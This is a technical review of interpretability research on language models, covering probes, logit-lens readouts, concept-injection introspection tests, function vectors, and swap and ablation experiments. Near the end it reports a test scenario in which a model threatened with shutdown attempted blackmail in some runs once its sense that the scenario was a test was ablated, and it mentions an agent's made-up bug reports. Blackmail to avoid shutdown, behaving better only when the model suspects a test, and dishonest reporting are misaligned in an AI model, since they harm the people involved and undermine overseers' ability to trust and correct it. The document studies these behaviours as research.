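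The online code adds up the probe's losses along its learning curve, as the training set grows. The Bayesian measure by Pimentel and Cotterell corresponds to a single point on that curve. It can be negative when data are scarce. With unlimited data, it approaches the usable information for the learner's family, or the mutual information if that family includes the true probabilities. Plotting the measure against the number of examples shows whether one layer is better than another only because its probe needs less data.

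### What final logits reveal about an image

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compared how much different stages of a model's computation reveal about an image. They asked three models that accept images questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". Some images were photographs and others were computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects. They then used linear probes to predict properties of the scene from hidden states, tuned-lens readings or final logits. They kept all versions of an image in the same part of the data split. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the generated scenes.

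| Input to the probe | Color of the object in question | Size of the object in question | Error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens readings of "Yes" and "No" at all layers | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Same number of top final logits as tuned-lens readings | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |

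The study reports accuracy and error instead of bits, but Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information. For K equally common values and an error rate e, the bound is log₂ K − H(e) − e · log₂(K − 1). If the eight colors are equally common, the bound is about 2.0 of the 3 bits at 85% accuracy, 1.0 at 62%, and almost 0 at 14%.

Some of this information comes from the question and not the picture. The question always names the object's shape and sometimes its color. Fedzechkina and colleagues checked for this and could still predict properties that the question didn't mention, though less accurately. The clearest example is the number of other objects, which no question mentions. The results also depended on the probe. With the same tuned lens readings, a small convolutional network reduced the error in predicting the number of other objects from 1.13 to 0.94, so the linear probe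 had missed some of the information.

Many commercial services show the 20 highest logits for each token. In a simulation limited to these 20 logits, the best accuracy on color was still 48% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 56% for LLaVA-7B. In tests on two tasks, performance was above chance with 100 training queries and began to level off at around 5,000.

### Information peaks at "thinking tokens"

Reasoning models often write words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" before they answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* that the mutual information between a model's hidden state and the correct answer jumps at such words. For 100 competition mathematics problems, they recorded the last layer's hidden state at every generated token. They also gave each model the correct answer by itself, recorded the resulting hidden state, and measured the dependence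 between the two sets of hidden states.

Their estimator, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), calculates how similar each pair of hidden states is, does the same for the answers, and gives a high score if pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. With enough data, HSIC can detect any kind of dependence, but it doesn't estimate mutual information in bits. Its size depends on the scale of the vectors and on a width setting, which the researchers chose by searching between 50 and 400. Doubling every vector would leave the mutual information unchanged but could change HSIC, so a jump in HSIC may reflect only a change in the geometry of the states.

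The reported values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The similarities lie between 0 and 1, so HSIC can't exceed 1 under the paper's formula. Yet in one comparison, the averages for three of the five reasoning models are between 3.3 and 4.0. The paper also shows a separate curve for each problem without explaining which collection of pairs is used to compute it.

Qian and colleagues count a step as a peak if its score exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common rule for outliers. Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, depending on the model. Normally distributed noise would exceed this threshold 0.35% of the time, so the lowest rate is barely above chance, though the others are well above it.

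The researchers applied the model's output matrix to the hidden states to find the words at the peaks. "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let" were common, but so were "The" and "to" in some models. Because these are last-layer states, they mainly encode the next token. A state just before "So" predicts the start of a sentence, and the state after a complete answer may do so too. The two could therefore be similar even if the first contains nothing about the solution. Comparing the states with answers to other problems would help rule this out.

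The paper proves that more information about the answer allows a lower error rate, but the proof concerns the mutual information between the answer and all the states together. Adding up the scores of individual steps would count repeated information more than once, since ten states that all contain the same bit provide only 1 bit together.

When the researchers prevented the models from writing these words, accuracy on mathematics problems fell markedly. Blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect, although equally frequent words would have been a fairer comparison. The result shows that the words matter for the reasoning that follows, but not that the states before them contain the answer. Blocking "Wait" stops the model from starting to check its work, which could lower accuracy even if those states contained no information about the answer.

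## Measuring concept information through the logit lens

A table of concepts against answers is easier to interpret when researchers know the right answer because they put the concept into the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into an open model, asked it which one it had received, and read the answer at each layer with the logit lens. They report the result in bits.

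Lindsey (2026) introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in October 2025. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, added a concept's vector to their hidden states on some trials, and asked what they noticed. With a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the production models never falsely reported an injection in 100 control trials. But the vector stayed active while the models wrote their answers, so it could have directly made them more likely to name the concept. Outside researchers also can't inspect Claude's layers.

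### Injecting a concept, then removing it

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model made for programming. Their concepts were cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. To get a vector for "cats", they compared the model's hidden states on prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", then took the main direction in which the states differed.

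The experiment relies on the KV cache, in which a model stores the keys and values that attention has computed for earlier tokens. It works as follows:

1. The first message explains that an injection may take place, and a fixed, almost empty reply follows. While the model processes this turn, the researchers add the concept's vector in layers 21 to 42.
2. They keep the cache and stop adding the vector.
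3. They append a second message that asks about the injection.
4. They record the model's probabilities for the next token, without letting it write anything.

The text is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer must come through the cache. From about layer 22, attention can bring information about the concept to the positions of the second message. Most reported figures are averages over the nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

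### Detection

To test detection, the researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes". They used 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six background documents. One description is accurate, one wrongly mentions fine-tuning, one is a vague question about whether some concept seems "particularly salient", and one uses poetic language about echoes. One document is empty. Another is an argument that language models can introspect, which includes Lindsey's abstract and an explanation of how information travels through the cache. The other four are a filler text, a piece about gardening, a history of introspection in human psychology, and a poetic text about salience.

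With the accurate description and no document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document about introspection in language models, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. If half of the trials contain an injection, the second result gives 0.21 bits of information about whether one took place, out of a possible 1 bit, while the first gives less than 0.0001 bits.

Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from 42% to 70% for the accurate description and from 68% to 84% for the vague one. The vague description worked best with the filler text. The documents are part of the first message, so the vector is added to more tokens when a document is longer. Under the accurate description, filler of the same length helped only slightly, so length doesn't explain the result there, but it could explain much of the improvement under the vague description.

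To check that the injection doesn't just make the model say "yes", the researchers also asked 34 unrelated questions. Under the accurate description, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. It moved by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, it moved more on these questions than on the question about the injection.

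The tiny shifts on obvious questions are weaker evidence than they look. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% means raising its logit by 4.4 relative to that of "no". If "yes" starts at one in a million, the same rise brings it only to 0.008%, too small to see on a plot of percentages. Comparing logits avoids this problem. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared them on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the yes/no test is confounded in small models, though perhaps not in large ones.

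Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Over 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, while the concept vectors raised it by 21.1. An arbitrary disturbance of that size therefore isn't enough to produce the larger increase. However, a random vector may disturb later layers much less than a concept vector of the same length, so the impact-matched control in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* is a stricter comparison.

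### From answer digits to bits

A general push toward "yes" can't tell the model which of nine concepts it received, so identification is better evidence of information about the concept. The calculation has six steps:

1. Inject one concept into the first turn and remove the vector, as before.
2. Ask which concept, if any, the model received. The prompt lists the nine concepts and "no injection" in random order, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each.
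3. Apply the logit lens at one layer, keep only the logits of the ten digits, and convert them into probabilities.
4. Repeat with five orderings of the list, translate the digits back into concepts, and average. Each injected concept now has a row with ten probabilities.
5. Delete the "no injection" column and rescale every row to add up to 1. This leaves a 9 by 9 table.
6. Compute the mutual information, giving each injected concept the same weight.

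In the last step,

I = H(prediction) − H(prediction | concept)

The first term is the entropy of the average row, and the second is the average entropy of the individual rows. The maximum for nine concepts is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

The table contains probabilities instead of counts, so the result is the information in a digit drawn from the readout's probabilities. With only five orderings, some differences between rows could still come from the model's preference for certain digits. A baseline with shuffled labels would show how much these differences add to the result.

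At layer 62, the accurate description gave 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document about introspection. Across all 24 prompts, the results ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits. These figures are best understood as the information this readout finds, because the hidden state itself probably contains close to the full 3.17 bits in every condition, as with any injected concept. A more helpful document can't raise that maximum, but it can lead the model to represent the information in a form that shows up in the digits.

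### What 1.05 bits can hide

The table gives the readout behind the 1.05 bits. "Average probability" is how much probability the concept receives across all nine injections.

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
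| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

Programming and truth have near-perfect scores in the first column, but together they receive 75% of the probability overall. When the researchers injected one of the other eight concepts, the readout gave "programming" 36% on average. Some of that model's near-perfect score on programming may therefore come from a general bias toward that answer, which would not be surprising in a model trained for code.

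On average, the right concept gets a probability of 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing. Programming, truth and love account for most of this. Injecting bread made "bread" no more likely than usual, and injecting death made "death" less likely.

The mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the average-probability column, which is only 2.06 bits because so much of the probability goes to two concepts. Since the mutual information is 1.05 bits, the rows have an average entropy of about 1.01 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely answers.

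For comparison, a readout that always showed whether the concept belonged to a certain group of four or to the other five, but nothing else, would provide 0.99 bits. The figure of 1.05 bits is about the same amount of information, though it doesn't mean that the readout sorts the concepts this way.

Consistent mistakes also count toward the total, as in the rotated layer example. The readout gives "death" for fear more often than it gives "fear", and if it rarely gives "death" for other concepts, that mistake adds to the 1.05 bits.

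### Removing "no injection" and choosing the best prompt

Deleting the "no injection" option changes the question from "which concept, if any?" to "which of the nine concepts, if it had to be one?" Suppose there are only two equally likely concepts, and in both cases the readout puts 99% on "no injection" and 1% on the right concept. The readout then provides 0.01 bits of information about the concept. After deleting "no injection" and rescaling, the readout puts 100% on the right concept in both cases, and the information rises to 1 bit.

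The procedure is a sensible way to test whether a small part of the readout depends on the concept. The score isn't evidence that the model would report the injection, and two prompts with the same score could differ greatly in how often the model answers "no injection". Rescaling also gives equal weight to concepts the model almost always denies and concepts it readily reports.

The prompt combining the poetic description with the document about human introspection scored highest, at 1.66 bits. With this prompt, the readout gave programming 99.9%, death 89% and truth 86% when the researchers had injected them, but it never identified cats or bread. Death had only 5.9% with the prompt in the table above, so the concepts the readout can identify depend heavily on the prompt.

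The figure of 1.66 bits is the best result from 24 prompts, so it may not represent the model's ability more generally. An earlier version with 16 prompts reached a maximum of 1.36 bits, according to a forum post by the same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues). The best prompt in the later version used a document that was not in the earlier set. Chance probably explains only a small part of the increase, because the results hardly varied between versions of the vectors. The bigger problem is that nobody knows whether the same prompt would be best for a different set of nine concepts.

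The researchers chose the concepts before running the identification test, partly because the model detected them well. They regard their figures as lower bounds, since a list designed for identification could score higher. The figures are lower bounds on what chosen concepts could achieve, but a random list might well score lower. Without a list to choose from, the model couldn't name the concepts in its own words, though Claude sometimes could.

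Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that the mutual information is highest for a prompt where detection is at chance, so a prompt can yield 1.66 bits about which concept they injected but no useful answer about whether they injected anything. Across the 24 prompts, they found a correlation of 0.68 between the mutual information and sensitivity, the probability of "yes" after an injection. They tested the correlation by reordering whole descriptions and documents (p = 0.007) and took it as a sign of a common ability. But sensitivity ignores false alarms, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" on every trial has perfect sensitivity. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how willing each prompt makes the model to claim an injection.

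### The rise and fall across layers

The logit lens shows little difference between trials with and without an injection until about layer 48. The difference in the probability of "yes" is largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approaches 100% after an injection, and falls sharply in the last two or three layers. The mutual information follows a similar pattern, peaking at layers 61 and 62 for the accurate description and dropping sharply in the last two layers.

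As with the probe curves, the information may be present before layer 48 despite the late start. This readout depends on the digit next to the concept in the list, so the lens would not detect "truth" in a state that encodes the concept but not yet its digit.

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so the drop shows that a sampled answer contains less information than a reading at layer 62. The researchers suggest, but do not test, three possible causes: training that discourages claims about inner states, assumptions about AI assistants picked up from ordinary text, and a cautious default on unusual questions.

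A less interesting possibility is that the readout only becomes less confident, which can lower the mutual information even if the ranking of the concepts stays the same. Suppose the right digit's logit is always 5 above the other eight, which are equal. The readout then gives the right digit a probability of 95%, and the mutual information is 2.73 bits. If later layers shrink the gap to 1, the right digit still ranks first, but its probability falls to 25% and the mutual information to 0.11 bits. Mutual information computed from only the top-ranked digit would be 3.17 bits in both cases. Plotting it as well would show whether the last layers mix up the concepts or just spread the probabilities more evenly.

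At layer 62, the logit lens leaves out whatever the last two layers add, so a "yes" there does not mean that the model output "yes" and then changed it.

### Results on larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment on two 80-layer models, using three versions of each vector. "Accuracy" in the table means detection under the accurate description.

| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, document on AI introspection | Highest mutual information | Correlation with sensitivity |
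|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% | 1.66 bits | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% | 0.92 bits | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% | 1.19 bits | 0.19 |

Both larger models show a late drop, with the highest mutual information at layer 78. Most other results from the first model don't replicate in them. The document that helped the first model brought Llama below chance, mainly because it made Llama report an injection on 97% of trials without one. Qwen2.5-72B reached 97% detection accuracy with its best prompt, but its highest mutual information was well below that of the smaller Qwen model. Neither larger model shows a statistically significant correlation between identification and sensitivity (p = 0.32 and 0.48), so there is little support for a common ability outside the first model.

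### Persistence or recognition?

The correct digit shows that a trace of the injected concept reached the readout. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that this isn't evidence that the model recognized the injection. An effect can persist in the cache without the model detecting anything unusual.

One possible mechanism is that the vector for "truth" changes the cached first turn. When the model later reads a list that includes "truth", that item would fit the earlier context slightly better than the others, so its digit would get a higher logit. The model would choose the right digit in much the same way if the first turn had been about truth, so it would not have to represent that someone had changed its hidden states.

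Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses and Llama in up to 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But both models were poor at naming the concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect something unusual without being able to identify it.

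In another experiment on Qwen, they stopped the injection before the model started its answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in a response than wrong ones. Both results suggest that much of the time, the model names the concept correctly because the vector pushes it toward that concept as it writes. *Latent Introspection* rules out that explanation for its own results by removing the vector before the question and asking for a digit from a shuffled list, but it doesn't rule out persistence.

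Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the objection. They now describe their finding as concept-specific intervention reporting, in which the injected representation persists and later processing uses it to answer. They also concede that a general sense of something unusual, together with the persisting representation, could produce both the "yes" answers and the correct digits. This reading seems right. A signal with no content can't explain the 1.05 bits of information about the concept, but that information doesn't show that the model treats the concept as injected.

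The two studies agree that detection drops in late layers. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials where their models denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high in the middle layers as in control trials, then fell in late layers. On unrelated questions, injection lowered the ratio. Both studies also found that results depend on details of the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald withdrew an earlier claim about direct access to internal states after finding that a longer prompt could produce the contrast they had based it on.

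### Can the model tell an injection from a prompt?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent something about those states, such as "my normal processing was altered". Concept injection meets the first condition by design. The second is harder to test, because a model could also be accurate by simply reporting an injection whenever its hidden state is unusually large.

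Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but leave its hidden states unchanged. If a model detects injections specifically, it should treat these trials differently from injections. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often classified them as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a separate answer, the models still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular.

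This is a strong objection to treating a "yes" as evidence of self-monitoring. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes the hidden states, so a model that confuses the two may have access to its states without knowing what changed them. Singh and colleagues similarly allow that a genuine monitor could be unaware of where a state came from. In *Latent Introspection*, the false description about fine-tuning worked about as well as the accurate one, which also suggests that the model doesn't know what kind of change occurred.

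Singh and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that this model detected injections poorly without a document, but with 79% to 94% accuracy when given the accurate description and any document. The failure therefore seems to depend on the prompt.

Neither study has applied this comparison to the nine-concept table. A researcher could mention a concept in the first turn instead of injecting it, and compute the mutual information the same way. If the two tables were similar, the mutual information would measure which concept is prominent in the earlier context, regardless of how it got there.

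### A mechanism for detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce a "yes" after an injection. They describe two kinds of features, which are learned patterns in the MLPs. "Evidence carriers" each respond to certain directions and become more active as the injection gets stronger. "Gates" in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

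To test this, the researchers set the most important gates back to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the model was forced to begin its answer with a claim of detection, the share of trials in which it could name the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and identification therefore seem to rely on largely different parts of the model. Many evidence carriers respond to particular concepts, but they feed into the same gates, so the model can use information about the concept to answer "yes" without passing on which concept it was.

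The default "no" appears to come from training after the initial language modeling. The base version of Gemma output "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection. In a family of OLMo models, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing a refusal-related direction from the chat version of Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

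Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the gates a plausible counterpart to the late drop in their own model, but they haven't looked for gates in that model. Gates that promote "no" could explain why the probability of "yes" falls, but they don't explain the drop in mutual information as easily. If the late layers only raised the probability of "no injection", the relative probabilities of the nine concepts would stay the same, and deleting that option and rescaling the rows would undo the effect. Something in the last two layers must also change the concepts' probabilities relative to one another.

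## Testing whether the model uses what a readout finds

The 1.05 bits in the concept-injection experiment measure what a readout finds, which may differ from what the model uses. A readout can find content that has no effect on the answer, or miss content that the answer depends on.

### The right color in the image, the wrong color in the answer

A model that accepts images may call a red traffic light green. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked how often such a model fails to encode the color and how often it encodes it but still answers wrongly. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 photographs, with multiple-choice questions about the color, material or shape of one object.

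The readout applies the logit lens to the image patches that cover the object. For a yellow car, it takes the best-ranked spelling of "yellow" and computes the share of other color tokens that rank below it. A logistic regression then combines these shares from all layers and predicts whether the patches show something yellow. A separate probe tests for evidence of the car itself. The patches come before the question in the model's input, so their hidden states can't reflect the question or the list of answers.

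When the model answered wrongly, the probes still found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. Some of these detections must be false, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let n be the share of errors in which the probes find nothing, and r the share in which they would find nothing if the evidence were truly absent. The share of errors with evidence is then at least

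1 − n/r

Nobody can observe r directly, so the researchers replaced it with the share of errors in which the probes find nothing after noise is added to the object. This gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, n is 15.6%, which implies an r of about 69%. The bound holds if the probes wrongly find evidence in no more than about 31% of the errors where it is absent. The true rate could be higher, because errors may be unusually misleading cases. In a dark photograph, the probes might read "brown" from a table's patches because tables are often brown, even if the model has encoded nothing about this table's color.

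The probes also have an easier task than the model, because the researchers give them the object's location. They score each color separately, so they might detect evidence for "green" as well as "red". "Unused" is also a strong word for this result, because the evidence could have raised the probability of "red" from 5% to 40% while "green" remained more likely.

An intervention partly supports the diagnosis. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention that text positions pay to the object's patches by about 7.4 before renormalization. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. Some corrections could be luck, since a wrong answer about shape that changes at random to one of the four other options will be right a quarter of the time. The gap between 25.2% and 12% is more informative,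 though objects without detectable evidence may also be harder to recognize for other reasons.

### A vector that works but can't be read

The opposite error is to conclude that a state contains nothing the model can use because the state is unreadable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studies this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without instructions or examples. The vector for naming capitals is the last token's average hidden state over 15 prompts with correct worked examples, minus its average over 15 prompts without any. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a new prompt should make the model name a capital.

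The study covers 12 tasks on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, for 72 combinations. Steering counts as successful if accuracy is above 10%. The logit lens counts as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token is among its top ten in more than 10% of cases.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

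The two results agree in most combinations but disagree in ten, sometimes widely. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector at layer 4 brought accuracy on capitals to 88.0%, while the correct token was in the logit lens's top ten only 5.6% of the time.

However, these two figures come from different runs. The lens was applied to the model without the vector, and its best score, 5.6%, is at the last layer, where it gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered model therefore rarely predicted the capital, so there may have been no answer for the lens to detect.

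The study also applied the lens to steered runs, which is a fairer test. For capitals on the same model, the lens score was still at most 7.8%. But the lens score is based only on the next token, while the steering score counts a correct answer anywhere in the next five. If the steered model starts with a line break or "the", the lens score is zero, even though the steering score can still be perfect.

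Applying the output step to the vectors themselves gives better evidence. Some vectors raised accuracy above 90%, yet their top 50 tokens were mostly unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "oman". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of these tokens were correct outputs, depending on the model. This makes sense if the vector works like an instruction. A vector that means "name the capital" doesn't have to point toward Paris or any other capital, and the logit lens is built to show words the model might write next.

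The tuned lens hardly helped. The study lists 14 exceptions in this check instead of ten, and 13 of them remained. The study used only a diagonal matrix for this lens. It also trained the lens to minimize the squared distance to the final hidden state, so the largest entries dominate the training, whether or not they affect the answer.

A small nonlinear network did better, closing five of the ten gaps in the table. On naming a word's first letter, both lenses found the correct token 8.1% of the time on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The network reached 91.2% at layer 38 of 42, compared with 34.6% for a control network trained on shuffled labels, so the letter was present in a form that neither lens could find. For the colors of objects, the network scored 82–88%, but the control did at least as well, because ten guesses cover most common colors. The study describes the five remaining cases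 as invisible to every decoder tested, but the network may have had too little data, with fewer than 100 examples per task.

### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether a model uses a direction that a lens has identified, researchers can change the hidden state along that direction only. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this mainly with swaps. If v_s and v_t are the Jacobian lens's directions for "soccer" and "rugby", and V is the matrix with these two columns, the swap is

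c = V⁺h
h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds how much of each direction the state contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. The part of the state outside the two directions stays the same. For example, if the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 0.5, 7) becomes (0.5, 3, 7).

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. When they used the lens's own directions to make the swap, the new item became one of the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

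Some of this success is expected, because the Jacobian lens is built from effects on the output. The researchers therefore also derived a vector for each concept without the lens. For rugby, they took the hidden state after "Tell me about rugby", just before the model's reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a lens component, which is the best approximation they could build from 16 of the lens's directions, and a remainder.

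The lens component contains only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their values from an unmodified run. The remainder had apparently worked by causing later layers to write the concept into those directions.

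All the changes in this experiment had the same norm, so no direction could have a larger effect just because the change along it was larger. But this design compares directions at equal strength rather than at their normal strengths. The lens component accounts for 6–7% of the variance, which makes it only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the test makes it relatively stronger than it is in an ordinary run. A related experiment partly addresses this concern. When the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it noticed, the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

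### Swapping an intermediate step

Naming a concept is close to what the Jacobian lens measures, so multi-step questions are a harder test. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, similar swaps made the new concept's answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

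The "spider" direction might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by making the swap at different layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

They also repeated the split into components on 90 prompts, this time with vectors averaged from several prompts that imply the same hidden concept. The table compares these results with those for naming an item.

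| What the researchers swapped | Item named: new item in top five | Multi-step question: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens directions clamped | 0% | 6% |

In the multi-step experiment, the lens component accounts for 10–15% of the variance. The remainder has a larger effect here than in the naming experiment, and most of that effect again passes through the lens directions. So the model can use the remainder, mainly as an input to later layers that write to those directions.

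Swaps can also change what the model plans to write. When the model was about to end a couplet with "coming fight", replacing "fight" with "light" made it write "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", replacing the English directions "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". This result is stronger evidence than a lens reading alone that English-labeled directions matter for Chinese output, but it doesn't show whether those directions encode English words or concepts that lie close to those words.

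### Readable in four tasks, used in two

The same paper gives a clear example of content that is readable but that the model doesn't use for a particular task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text didn't name, and set four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switches languages. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks.

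Swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens changed the language the model named to French and the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Both tasks require information about the language, so the model must have obtained it another way, perhaps from states at the passage's tokens or from directions that the lens doesn't show.

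A readout can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continues text whose lines are roughly equal in length, it breaks the new lines at about the right place. The Jacobian lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently tracks length while it continues the text, but in a form that the lens misses. Unlike a function vector, this length information comes from the model's ordinary processing.

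### Removing concepts, and what to compare with

Ablation removes a concept instead of swapping in the wrong one, to test what the model can do without it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because deleting the answer itself would do little to explain how the model reached it.

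With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a text were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could read intermediate results from the text.

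Such results need a control, because any large change to hidden states can harm a model. Removing random directions is a weak control because it barely changes the state. In a state with 4,096 entries, ten random directions contain on average about 0.24% of the squared length, while the ten most active lens directions usually contain more. A norm-matched control makes an unrelated change of the same size as the ablation. The researchers used one when they studied how models describe their experiences. Ablation made the descriptions much more mechanical, while the matched changes barely affected them.

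Researchers can also apply the same ablation to a different model as a control. After the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work, it also became more honest without interruption. On reports about software bugs that an agent had made up, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is worst. Removing lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. General damage would probably have affected both models. On a second benchmark, the ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that effect was not specific to the training.

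Ablation can also show how a concept affects safety-relevant behavior. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is given information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens shows words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed about 30 directions for such concepts, the share of runs in which the model's output called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still did not attempt blackmail in most runs, so treating the scenario as a test explains only part of its good behavior.

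### What a successful intervention leaves open

An intervention can create a hidden state that ordinary text never produces, and how later layers respond to it may reveal little about how they normally process text. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites research by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on "dormant pathways". Steering can change the output through these pathways even though they are disconnected from where the information appears to be.

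A state with three entries, (a, b, c), shows how this can happen. Both a and c are +1 in prompts about France and −1 in prompts about Italy, while b is always 0. Later layers do not use a, and the model outputs "Paris" if c + 2b is positive and "Rome" if it is negative.

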